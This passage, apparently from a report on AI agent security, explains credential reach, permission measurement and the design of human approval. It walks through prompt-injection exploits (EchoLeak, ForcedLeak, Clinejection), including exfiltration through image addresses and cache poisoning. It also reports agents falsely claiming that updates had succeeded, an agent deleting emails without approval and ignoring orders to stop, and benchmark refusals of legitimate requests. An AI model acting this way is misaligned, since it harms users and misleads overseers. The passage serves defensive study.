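and reach stops growing when no stored credential opens anything new. Here $R_0$ contains four systems and $R_1$ contains eight. If payroll stored a key to another eight, $R_2$ would contain sixteen. Real keys often overlap or open only one thing, so reach doesn't have to double each time. Still, the starting permissions can badly understate where an attack ends.

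The agent can use the key only if it has a suitable tool, such as one that runs code. Without one, it can still send the key to the attacker, who can then log in without the agent if the systems accept outside connections.

Goel tested how readily an agent exposes credentials, using a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools. In one scenario, secrets were stored in environment variables, which are settings that any program the agent starts can read. Without safeguards, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Goel designed the scenario to show this risk, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens in real companies. Goel also describes a less obvious way for an agent to reach credentials. The agent may run in an isolated container with few permissions but be able to start a pipeline that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs with much stronger credentials,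 and its logs may contain tokens that the agent can read.

Some records can also serve as credentials. Many services send password-reset links by email, so anyone who can read a mailbox may be able to take over the accounts linked to it. An agent that only reads email can therefore reach much more than its list of tools suggests.

### Measuring reach

The number of files an agent can read is a poor measure of how much valuable data it can reach. If 30,000 of the manager's 40,000 documents are old canteen menus, deleting them cuts the count by three quarters but makes almost no difference to an attacker. Deleting the setup note cuts the count by only 0.0025% but halves the number of reachable systems. Duplicates also inflate the count, since forty copies of a contract hold the same secret as one. A database export that may hold the details of 50,000 customers counts as a single file.

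Permission counts can be misleading. Oso, which sells permissions software, and Cyera, a data-security company, analysed 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and found that 96% went unused over 90 days. Much of this surplus was in rarely used software, since in most applications only 4% of workers did anything. Those who did used 17% of the permissions available to them. The 83% they left unused is probably the more relevant figure for an agent that works only in an application its user opens every day.

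Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* defines a permission as an action combined with a type of resource. Someone who can read 500 sales records and opens one has used 100% of that permission, but only 0.2% of the records. Oso therefore measured access to data separately, and found that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. It concludes that they have roughly ten times the access they need. That overstates the excess, because an accountant who opens the tax files once a year still needs them. An agent summarising today's email doesn't need those files, so the figure is more worrying when applied to agents.

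Accounts and software often have more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. One unnecessary permission may be enough for a workflow to count as over-privileged, so the second figure doesn't measure how much surplus access the workflows had. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), an academic study of third-party apps for Microsoft 365, also found that over-privileged access was common. Only 1,069 of the thousands of apps published both a description and the permissions they request, so customers often can't check what an app can access before installing it.

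Surveys that ask companies about their agents are weaker evidence. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports research by the vendor Cequence Security and the analyst firm EMA. It found that 33% of agents had only the access they needed, but 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more than necessary. These findings contradict each other. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions. The word "intended" matters because an agent can exceed what its owner intended without exceeding what the owner granted. Cequence and Zenity both sell security products for AI agents.

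The survey figures on shared credentials look much lower. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that just 3% of organisations acknowledge that their agents share or inherit credentials. That is hard to reconcile with how often products let an agent act with its user's permissions, and respondents may have understood "inherit" more narrowly. The article also reports that only 34.2% check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act. The others rely on periodic reviews or permissions they set once, so an agent's access can easily outlast the job it was for.

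A better measure would weight each item by the harm it could do. Ajar does this for tool calls. It generates calls that a task doesn't need, offers them to whatever defence stands between the agent and its tools, and calculates

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allows}}{\text{total weight of all the unneeded calls}}$$

The weights are 1, 3, 9 and 27, and they rise with how far an action's effects spread and whether anyone can undo them. Suppose a defence blocks 27 harmless reads, each weighted 1, but allows one payment to a stranger, weighted 27. It blocks 96% of the unneeded calls, but its leakage is 50%. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, and two had almost the same leakage but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The agent completed more tasks under the one with slightly less leakage,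 so tighter access didn't have to make it less useful.

Ajar's weights, however, don't reflect how valuable the data is. They depend on an action's side effects, and reading falls into the lowest tier, so reading a canteen menu and reading a working key to payroll would both weigh 1. To measure reach, a company would have to weight the data by its value, trace each stored credential to whatever it opens, and repeat the exercise when the software changes. It should look at the employees with the widest access as well as the average employee, because the attacker chooses where to send the injection and anyone can find a finance director's email address.

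### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, discovered it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software flaws.

Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, her stored files, internal company sites and her chat history, but it did not load all of this at once. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attack could take only what was in the model's context at that moment: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved for it, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and her company. The employee's question largely determined which of the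 data Copilot could access entered the context, so a question about holiday rules would have exposed much less than one about a planned takeover.

The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email that read like ordinary instructions to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter did not recognise it.
2. Some time later, the employee asked Copilot a question about her work. Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents.
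3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and placed sensitive information inside the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The request carried the information to the attacker's server.

Two other safeguards should have stopped this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside pages on request, so it passed the data to an outside site. The attack worked even though Copilot had no tool for sending messages.

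Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never had to open the email or follow a link. She did have to use Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, assumes that the victim does so at least occasionally. Aim Labs wrote a long email that touched on many common workplace topics, so that many different questions would retrieve it. The email also got Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

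Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the relevant types of links and images from incoming content. They also describe reported options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These measures address how an attacker reaches Copilot and how data leaves it, but they don't change Copilot's access to internal files. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Microsoft's guidance, updated on 18 August, keeps the same permission rule.

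Permissions limited the size of the leak, because Copilot couldn't retrieve a file that the employee wasn't allowed to open. They may not have been able to prevent the leak itself, since Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. The flaw's severity scores don't depend on how many files the victim could open. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to the record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The two organizations disagree over whether the flaw let an attacker cross from one security domain into another and alter data as well as read it.

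Nobody has reported a real theft using EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of attackers' methods causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", but the exfiltration they describe was a demonstration by researchers. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and on 14 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the state of exploitation as "none". Both statements date from around the time EchoLeak was disclosed. Outsiders would struggle to check them, because Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers and a victim would have seen few signs of a theft.

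## Which operations are dangerous

A list of an agent's tools doesn't show which of its operations are dangerous. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked internal data although it had no tool for sending messages. It is better to look at effects and call an operation consequential if it changes something outside the conversation or sends information out of the organisation. This covers both a private calendar entry and a bank transfer, so four questions help to judge how dangerous each operation is: whether anyone can undo it, whether it crosses the organisation's boundary, how many people or systems it affects, and whether it grants new permissions.

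### Four questions about an operation

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, distinguishes between whether an operation can be undone technically and whether it can be undone in practice. Suppose an injection makes the purchasing agent cancel an order. The manager can enter the order again that afternoon, but if the supplier has sold the stock by then, the company still won't get the goods. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes of reversibility and treats a class as a promise of recovery, which the company has to keep with its own backups and procedures. A deletion, for example, is reversible only if a working backup exists and somebody notices the loss in time.

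The boundary matters because an administrator can reverse many changes inside the company, but recovering money or information sent outside depends on whoever has it, and an attacker won't return it.

How many people or systems an operation affects depends on both the number of things it acts on and how much else relies on them. For example, deleting a shared price table removes only one file but may stop every order in the company. *AURA-Eval* therefore scores these two factors separately.

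Whether an operation grants access needs to be a separate question, because such a grant looks harmless on the other questions. An administrator can withdraw the access in seconds, but until then the attacker can use it without the agent's help. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for agents' actions, includes whether an action gives someone standing access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action by risk. It ranks giving credentials to another agent as riskier than filing a report with a regulator, even though it classes the filing as irreversible.

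The table applies the questions to common operations in an ordinary company.

| Operation | Can anyone undo it? | Does it cross the boundary? | Who or what does it affect? | Does it grant permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Yes | No | The user | No |
| Sending an email to an outsider | No | Yes | The recipients and anyone they forward it to | Only if it contains a credential |
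| Deleting records | Only with a backup or version history | No | Everyone who relies on them | No |
| Paying an invoice | Sometimes, if the bank or payee cooperates | Yes | The company and the payee | No |
| Publishing code | Developers can withdraw it, but some users will already have run it | Yes | Everyone who installs it | Often, because it runs with each user's permissions |
| Changing access rights | Yes, but not what happened in the meantime | If an outsider gets access | The owners of whatever it opens | Yes |
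| Running code | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Depends on the code |

Running code has no fixed place on the scale because, with the right credentials and connections, code can perform any of the other operations. The same is true of a tool that moves a mouse. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools published for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other software, and concludes that general-purpose tools like these add the most to what an agent can do. A cautious company would rate each one by the worst thing it could do where it runs.

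Even a narrow tool can belong in several rows. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns a risk tier to each combination of call and arguments, because a tool that deletes one record may delete all of them if the agent leaves out the filter. Operations can also be worse in sequence than alone. The top level in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* covers runs in which the agent completes two or more consequential actions of increasing severity, such as stealing data and then deleting it.

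The four questions don't measure how severe the harm is. A payment of \$500 and one of \$500,000 get the same answers, as do a leaked lunch menu and a leaked password. *Can You Undo It?* likewise says that its classes don't replace an assessment of severity or a check on whether the agent has authority to act.

### Why reading can send data out

A "read-only" agent can't change any records, but it may still be able to disclose them. To fetch a web page, a program has to send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and whoever runs the server can log the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to make a model request an address that contains private data. If the model does, the attacker can read the data in the log. Data can leak the same way when a chat window loads an image, as in EchoLeak, or previews a link.

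According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a fully autonomous read-only agent is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That seems right for an agent that reads company records and can't contact anything outside. But an agent that can read both the company's contracts and the open web has a way to send the contracts out, and a bad leak could cost more than a bad transfer.

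Other operations send information as a side effect. Moving a meeting on the user's calendar, for example, can also email every attendee. *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts this in the same tier as emailing outsiders or giving them permission to view a file.

ChatGPT loads a page automatically only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already recorded that exact address on the public web. An address that an injected agent has just composed from a contract price is very unlikely to be there. OpenAI found it inadequate to limit the agent to well-known sites, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. An agent could still leak information in principle through its choice of public address, but choosing one of $n$ addresses conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or three bits for a choice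 among eight, which is very little compared with an address that can hold a whole password.

### Sources and sinks

Source-and-sink analysis is a way to find dangerous combinations of the two before an attacker does. OpenAI's post on designing agents to resist prompt injection describes a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. The context matters because sending email, for example, is a normal part of the purchasing agent's job.

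A developer would first list every source, meaning a place where outsiders' text can enter. For the purchasing agent, these might be email, the suppliers' website and shared documents. The developer would then list every sink, meaning a place where the agent can have an effect. Here the sinks are sending email, placing orders, loading web addresses and giving the manager an answer. For each of the twelve source-sink pairs, the developer works out whether text from the source could influence what the agent does at the sink. In an agent with one shared context, the answer is usually yes for all twelve, since any text in the context can influence any later action. The developer then has to decide which sinks need a limit.

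According to OpenAI, filters usually miss well-developed attacks because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary background. This is a reason to concentrate on limits rather than on filtering the sources. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email that read like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. It worked 50% of the time in tests with a user request that suited it.

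OpenAI compares an agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps refunds, which limits the loss even when a deception succeeds. The comparison works well for payments but less well for secrets, because a cap can reduce a refund from \$5,000 to \$50, but leaking even a small part of a password is unacceptable.

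### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, that let an outsider steal customer data by filling in a web form. Noma Security, an AI security company, found it and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

Companies put a form on their websites to collect potential customers' details, which go into the customer database. An attacker could write instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process the new entry, the agent did the task but also followed the hidden instructions, looking up customer data and putting it into the address of an image. The request for the image sent the data to the attacker's server. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a demonstration in which researchers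 had the agent collect email addresses.

Salesforce allowed its pages to load content only from a list of approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as \$5. The domain had been trusted because of its owner, but the list recorded only its name. Once it was for sale, a request to it could go outside the company, even though nobody had edited the list or changed the agent.

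The source of the attacker's text is also easy to overlook. The agent read the text from the company's own customer database, where it was stored alongside entries that employees had written, so a developer who had listed the database as internal would have missed this source.

Salesforce took back the domain and began blocking agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list, so the protection depends on keeping that list current. Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that many other agent platforms were susceptible. Both news reports describe a demonstration by researchers and mention no real theft.

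### Clinejection

The whole attack path in ForcedLeak ran through a single agent. In Clinejection, an injected agent could reach the dangerous operation only through another program, which contained no language model.

Cline is an open-source coding tool hosted on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new problem reports, which GitHub calls issues. The agent could run code, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue, whose title went straight into the agent's prompt.

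The agent's other permissions were narrow. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, the agent could write to issues but only read the repository. Willison notes in a March 2026 post that it also had no access to the credentials for publishing new releases, which limited the damage an injection could do directly.

But the agent's job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. A cache is a store of files that automated jobs keep so that they don't have to download them again. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the original disclosure of the flaw, traced the path from there:

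1. Text in the title of an issue makes the agent run the attacker's code.
2. The code puts altered files in the shared cache.
3. The nightly job loads these files, and the attacker's code runs again, this time next to the publishing credentials.
4. The attacker steals the credentials and publishes a malicious release, which many users' machines install automatically.

The "nightly" credentials were more important than their name suggested. They could also publish the main releases, because the marketplaces for Cline's code-editor extension issue credentials to a publisher, not for a single product.

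Judged by itself, writing a file to a cache seems minor on all four questions. Anyone in charge of the cache can delete the file, nothing leaves GitHub, and nobody gets a new permission. The danger came from what the nightly job did with the file. The cache was a sink for the agent and a source for the nightly job, so an analysis of the agent alone would have missed that danger.

Claude obeyed the injection in every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository, though he doesn't say how many he ran. One likely reason is that he used the injection to request a software installation, which is a routine step for a coding agent. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that an attacker may not need to overcome a model's safety training if they request something the model would do anyway.

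Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After several more attempts to reach Cline, he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong credential for npm, a registry of software packages. The management page that staff used to check their work showed no active credentials. On 17 February somebody used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Nobody at Cline had noticed in those eight days that the credential still worked, although cancelling one looks like an easy way to end an attacker's access.

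The unauthorised version installed an extra program, OpenClaw, which is legitimate open-source software, and made no other substantive changes. It was available for about eight hours. A report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the tool's downloads at around 90,000 a week, which would mean roughly 4,300 in eight hours at an even rate. Rizwan states that nobody took user data and that the code-editor extension, which Cline had said passed 5 million installs, was unaffected. An attacker who wanted to steal developers' passwords could have used the same credential to do much more harm.

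The stolen credential and the unauthorised release are well documented. This attacker probably got in by injecting the agent, but nobody has proved it. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job's logs from 31 January to 3 February and considers the agent the most obvious way in, but he says the starting point is unclear.

### A simulated company with no reviewer

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than single cases can to showing how often planted text leads an agent to a harmful operation. The researchers tested 19 models on 22 and 23 October 2026 in a company simulated with their own firm's product. Each agent carried out employees' requests, and no person reviewed its actions. It used imitations of ten business systems, including Salesforce, Slack (chat) and Zendesk (customer support tickets).

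A gateway between the agent and these systems let it read everything, but blocked and recorded each attempted change. The graders treated an attempt as if it had succeeded. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one and made the final decision. Under the gateway's rules, fetching a web address counts as a read, so on the open internet the gateway would miss leaks like ForcedLeak. That matters less here because the requests go only to the company's simulated systems.

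Some records contained false text planted to mislead the agent. In one ticket, a customer claims that the company has already approved a 20% credit, but a linked staff record shows that it refused. Several tasks had a twin that looked the same but where the requested action was proper, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. In the twin of the credit task, staff had approved the credit.

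Each model tried 41 tasks three times. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918, or 40%, contained a violation.

| Violation | Runs | Models with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | 19 |
| Followed planted text | 266 | 19 |
| Sent sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | 18 |
| Made a promise that no record supports | 93 | 19 |
| Took or attempted an action against policy | 13 | 5 |
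| Refused a legitimate request | 7 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Amazon's Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, at 22% to 24% of their runs. Kimi K3 had the highest, at 55%. Nova Pro's rate was low largely because it often took no action. It completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly.

Sadon and colleagues don't report how many harmful changes the planted text caused, and the 266 runs are not a count of them. About 175 misled runs came from four tasks in which the agent answered a question about company records, and the result was a wrong answer to an employee. Other planted text was meant to make the agent promise a customer money. That is more serious because the message leaves the company and the customer may hold the company to it, but the paper gives no separate count. Almost all of the 13 actions against policy were attempts to purge records that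 the company had to keep, and the simulated user, not planted text, pressed for the purge.

Those 13 runs are also weak evidence that models resist injections aimed at destructive changes. The planted injections tried to make an agent report something false, ignore its instructions or mislead a customer. According to the paper's description, none was written to make an agent delete records, pay money or grant access.

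Some of the 266 runs don't involve prompt injection in the usual sense, because the planted text contained a false statement and no instruction. In the most successful case, the user asked the agent to check Slack first, and planted messages there claimed that a solved ticket had been reopened. Agents reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs, a mistake a new employee might also have made. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the wrong status in all three of its runs, though in one it added that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right status every time.

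The blocking may also have affected the results. In most tasks, the first attempted change returned an error message that the environment was read-only, which could discourage an agent from trying anything else. Grading rules that the team added after a first version of the results also raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%.

In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and inform the clinic. The gateway refused the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent still told the clinic that the record was up to date. An employee who suspects an injection therefore can't rely on the agent's account of what it did, and needs a log that another program keeps.

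## When an operation counts as confirmed

A log tells a company what its agent did, which is too late if the agent has already paid a stranger. Confirmation has to come earlier. It is approval of a specific operation, given before the operation takes effect and enforced by something other than the agent. Many products have approval buttons that don't meet this definition, so it helps to split it into five requirements:

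1. The approval is for one specific operation. The purchasing manager approves a payment of \$4,200 to a particular account, and the payment program carries out exactly that.
2. It comes before the effect. She can review an edited draft afterwards and restore the old version, but she can't unsend an email to a supplier.
3. It shows her the real content and destination, such as the full text of the email and the address it will go to.
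4. She is entitled to give it. If company rules let her approve orders up to \$10,000, her click doesn't confirm one for \$50,000. A line in a supplier's email claiming that her director has agreed confirms nothing.
5. A program outside the model enforces it. That program holds the payment until her approval arrives, so the agent can't skip the question.

An injected agent can exploit the lack of any one of these. Even when all five are met, the decision can still be wrong. If the manager believes the supplier has changed banks, she can confirm a payment to the attacker with every detail in front of her.

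### Approvals that fall short

The table applies the requirements to five common arrangements, assuming the user has authority to approve the operation and the product works as designed.

| Arrangement | One specific operation | Before the effect | Real content shown | Entitled approver | Enforced outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing "always allow" | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
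| Plan whose details later change | Only for unchanged steps | Yes | Only for unchanged steps | Yes | Only if a program compares each step with the plan |
| Summary written by the agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by a second model | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| "Ask first" rule in the agent's instructions | If the agent asks | If the agent asks | If the agent asks | If the agent asks | No |

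An "always allow" button approves one operation and every later one like it. The user can't have seen the later operations when she clicked, because they didn't exist yet. A rule that lets a coding agent run one named test is narrow, but a rule that lets it run any Python program allows almost everything, since the agent can write the program itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the people at OpenAI who use Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command that starts with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, observes that such rules silently widen what the agent may do. A company should count everything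 these rules allow as part of what the agent can do unconfirmed.

A clear advantage of plan approval is that people seem to read the plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users probably rejected some plans only because they wanted a different design, so the gap overstates how well plan approval catches danger.

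Approving a plan is a weak safeguard because the agent writes the plan before it has read all the material it will use to carry it out. Suppose the manager approves a plan to read the supplier's email, update the price list and send a reply. If hidden text in the email gets the agent to attach the company's contracts to that reply, the agent is still following the plan in outline. Approving a plan in Claude Code can also reduce later checks. Anthropic's documentation lists one option that approves the plan and lets a second model review what follows, and another that has the user approve each edit by hand. Approving a plan confirms an operation only if the plan states it in full and a program blocks anything that differs.

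An agent's summary of an operation can be accurate but leave out what makes the operation dangerous. An agent at Anthropic, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it, but a person who saw only "grant billing access" would have had no reason to refuse. If the agent has been prompt-injected, the attacker may also control what the summary says.

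Showing the raw command doesn't always make clear what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval requests were uninformative because they showed a command rather than its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some products instead show a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after the change. But displaying a request doesn't ensure that the user understands it, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, citing earlier research on permission prompts. Attackers can also manipulate the approval screen, so the program that carries out an operation should build the screen from the operation itself, not from the agent's description of it.

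### When a second model approves

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send an agent's request to a second model, which allows or blocks each operation separately before it runs. The agent can't overrule the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company withholds tool outputs from Claude Code's reviewer, so instructions in a hostile email can't reach it directly, and withholds the agent's own explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

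But the reviewer doesn't own the files or the money, so it can only estimate whether the user has consented. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic's reviewer let 17% of the actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

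A second model is therefore an automated check, not a confirmation. It may still be useful, and Meta's rule accepts a reliable automated check in place of a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of synthetic injections meant to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% with deletions and data tampering included, though they consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. Human and automated attackers also found ways to mislead the system in testing, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of reviewer to provide guarantees.

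Anthropic commissioned an outside test of auto mode, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models. This is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly every attempt without it, with an average of only 0.09% succeeding. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who adapted to the newer ones might do better.

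### A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting her emails without her approval, even though no attacker had injected a prompt.

In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Yue says her inbox was too large. Its contents filled the context window and triggered compaction, in which the program around the model condenses earlier parts of the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had first tested the agent on a small inbox, where the instruction worked, and that she called relying on it a "rookie mistake".

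She saw the agent deleting her emails and messaged it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she could stop the agent only by shutting down its processes on the computer where it ran. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Her screenshot shows the agent preparing to move mail to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of it.

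The rule and the orders to stop both failed because they were only text for the model to act on. If the mail program had held each deletion until Yue approved it, losing the instruction would have led to many approval requests but no lost emails. An "ask first" rule is even weaker against an injection, because the attacker's text can compete with the rule even while it is still in the context. Similarly, Anthropic's documentation warns that in auto mode, the second model respects a limit the user states in conversation, such as not publishing before she has reviewed the work, but compaction can remove the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to set a rule that the program enforces.

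### What agents do unconfirmed today

Coding agents have the best-documented defaults. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. According to the current documentation, interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, except for organisations under US health-privacy rules. In this mode, the agent edits files in the project folder without review, and a second model reviews most other actions. With few exceptions, the user has to decide only after that model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

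Codex limits where it can act without confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it normally reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and has no network access. It asks the user before editing anything outside that folder or using the network, unless the user has chosen to send these requests to Auto-review. Connected tools labelled as destructive always need approval, but this protection depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly.

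Claude's general-purpose apps, which can handle email and calendars, have let users choose a setting for each kind of action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists the settings as always allow, ask, and block. A user might let Claude read her calendar but require it to ask before inviting anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of these apps too, which extends it from code to people's email.

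When a second model reviews requests, few operations reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the permitted area and run without review. Auto-review checks the other 720 and blocks seven. Codex finds another way to proceed in four of those seven cases, and a person has to decide about the other three.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic's August post, 62% of users had at some point turned approvals off or clicked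 "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off.

The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, using a sample of nearly a million tool calls:

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appears irreversible | 0.8% |

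Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it often recorded human involvement where there was none, so the first two figures are upper limits. "Involved in some way" is also a much weaker condition than confirmation. Because the percentages are given separately, they don't show how many of the irreversible actions a person had approved.

Although small, the 0.8% share amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Nearly half the calls came from software development, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. For an agent that writes to suppliers, a higher share of actions would probably be irreversible. The study also judged each call separately, so it might well have counted the cache write in Clinejection as reversible, even though that write could lead to a malicious release.

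### Whether asking people works

Meta's rule requires supervision when an agent has all three risky properties, and people who favour human approval have good reasons. The manager knows things that aren't in the agent's context, such as what the supplier told her on the phone. She can refuse a payment even if the attacker fully controls the agent, as long as a separate program holds the payment. The company can hold her responsible for her decision. Even Anthropic, in the post announcing auto mode as the default, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

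The main objection is approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because nearly all the requests probably deserve approval. A better test would measure how often people approve requests they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous approval requests. While 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment, Anthropic replaced one approval request partway through each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

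The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure, because the testers missed 83% even near the start. They may already have been used to clicking through approvals in their ordinary work, or may not have understood the commands. They also had little reason to care, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify a change that also makes the product more convenient. Still, the gap is so large that anyone who relies on ordinary users to approve shell commands should have strong evidence that their users do much better.

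*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell and the typical proposed change didn't get smaller, so it's less likely that reviewers had become more lenient in general or had easier changes to review. They might still have learned, correctly, that certain agents deserved more trust. The study didn't measure how many harmful changes they let through.

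Data on actual harm show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could account for some of the difference.

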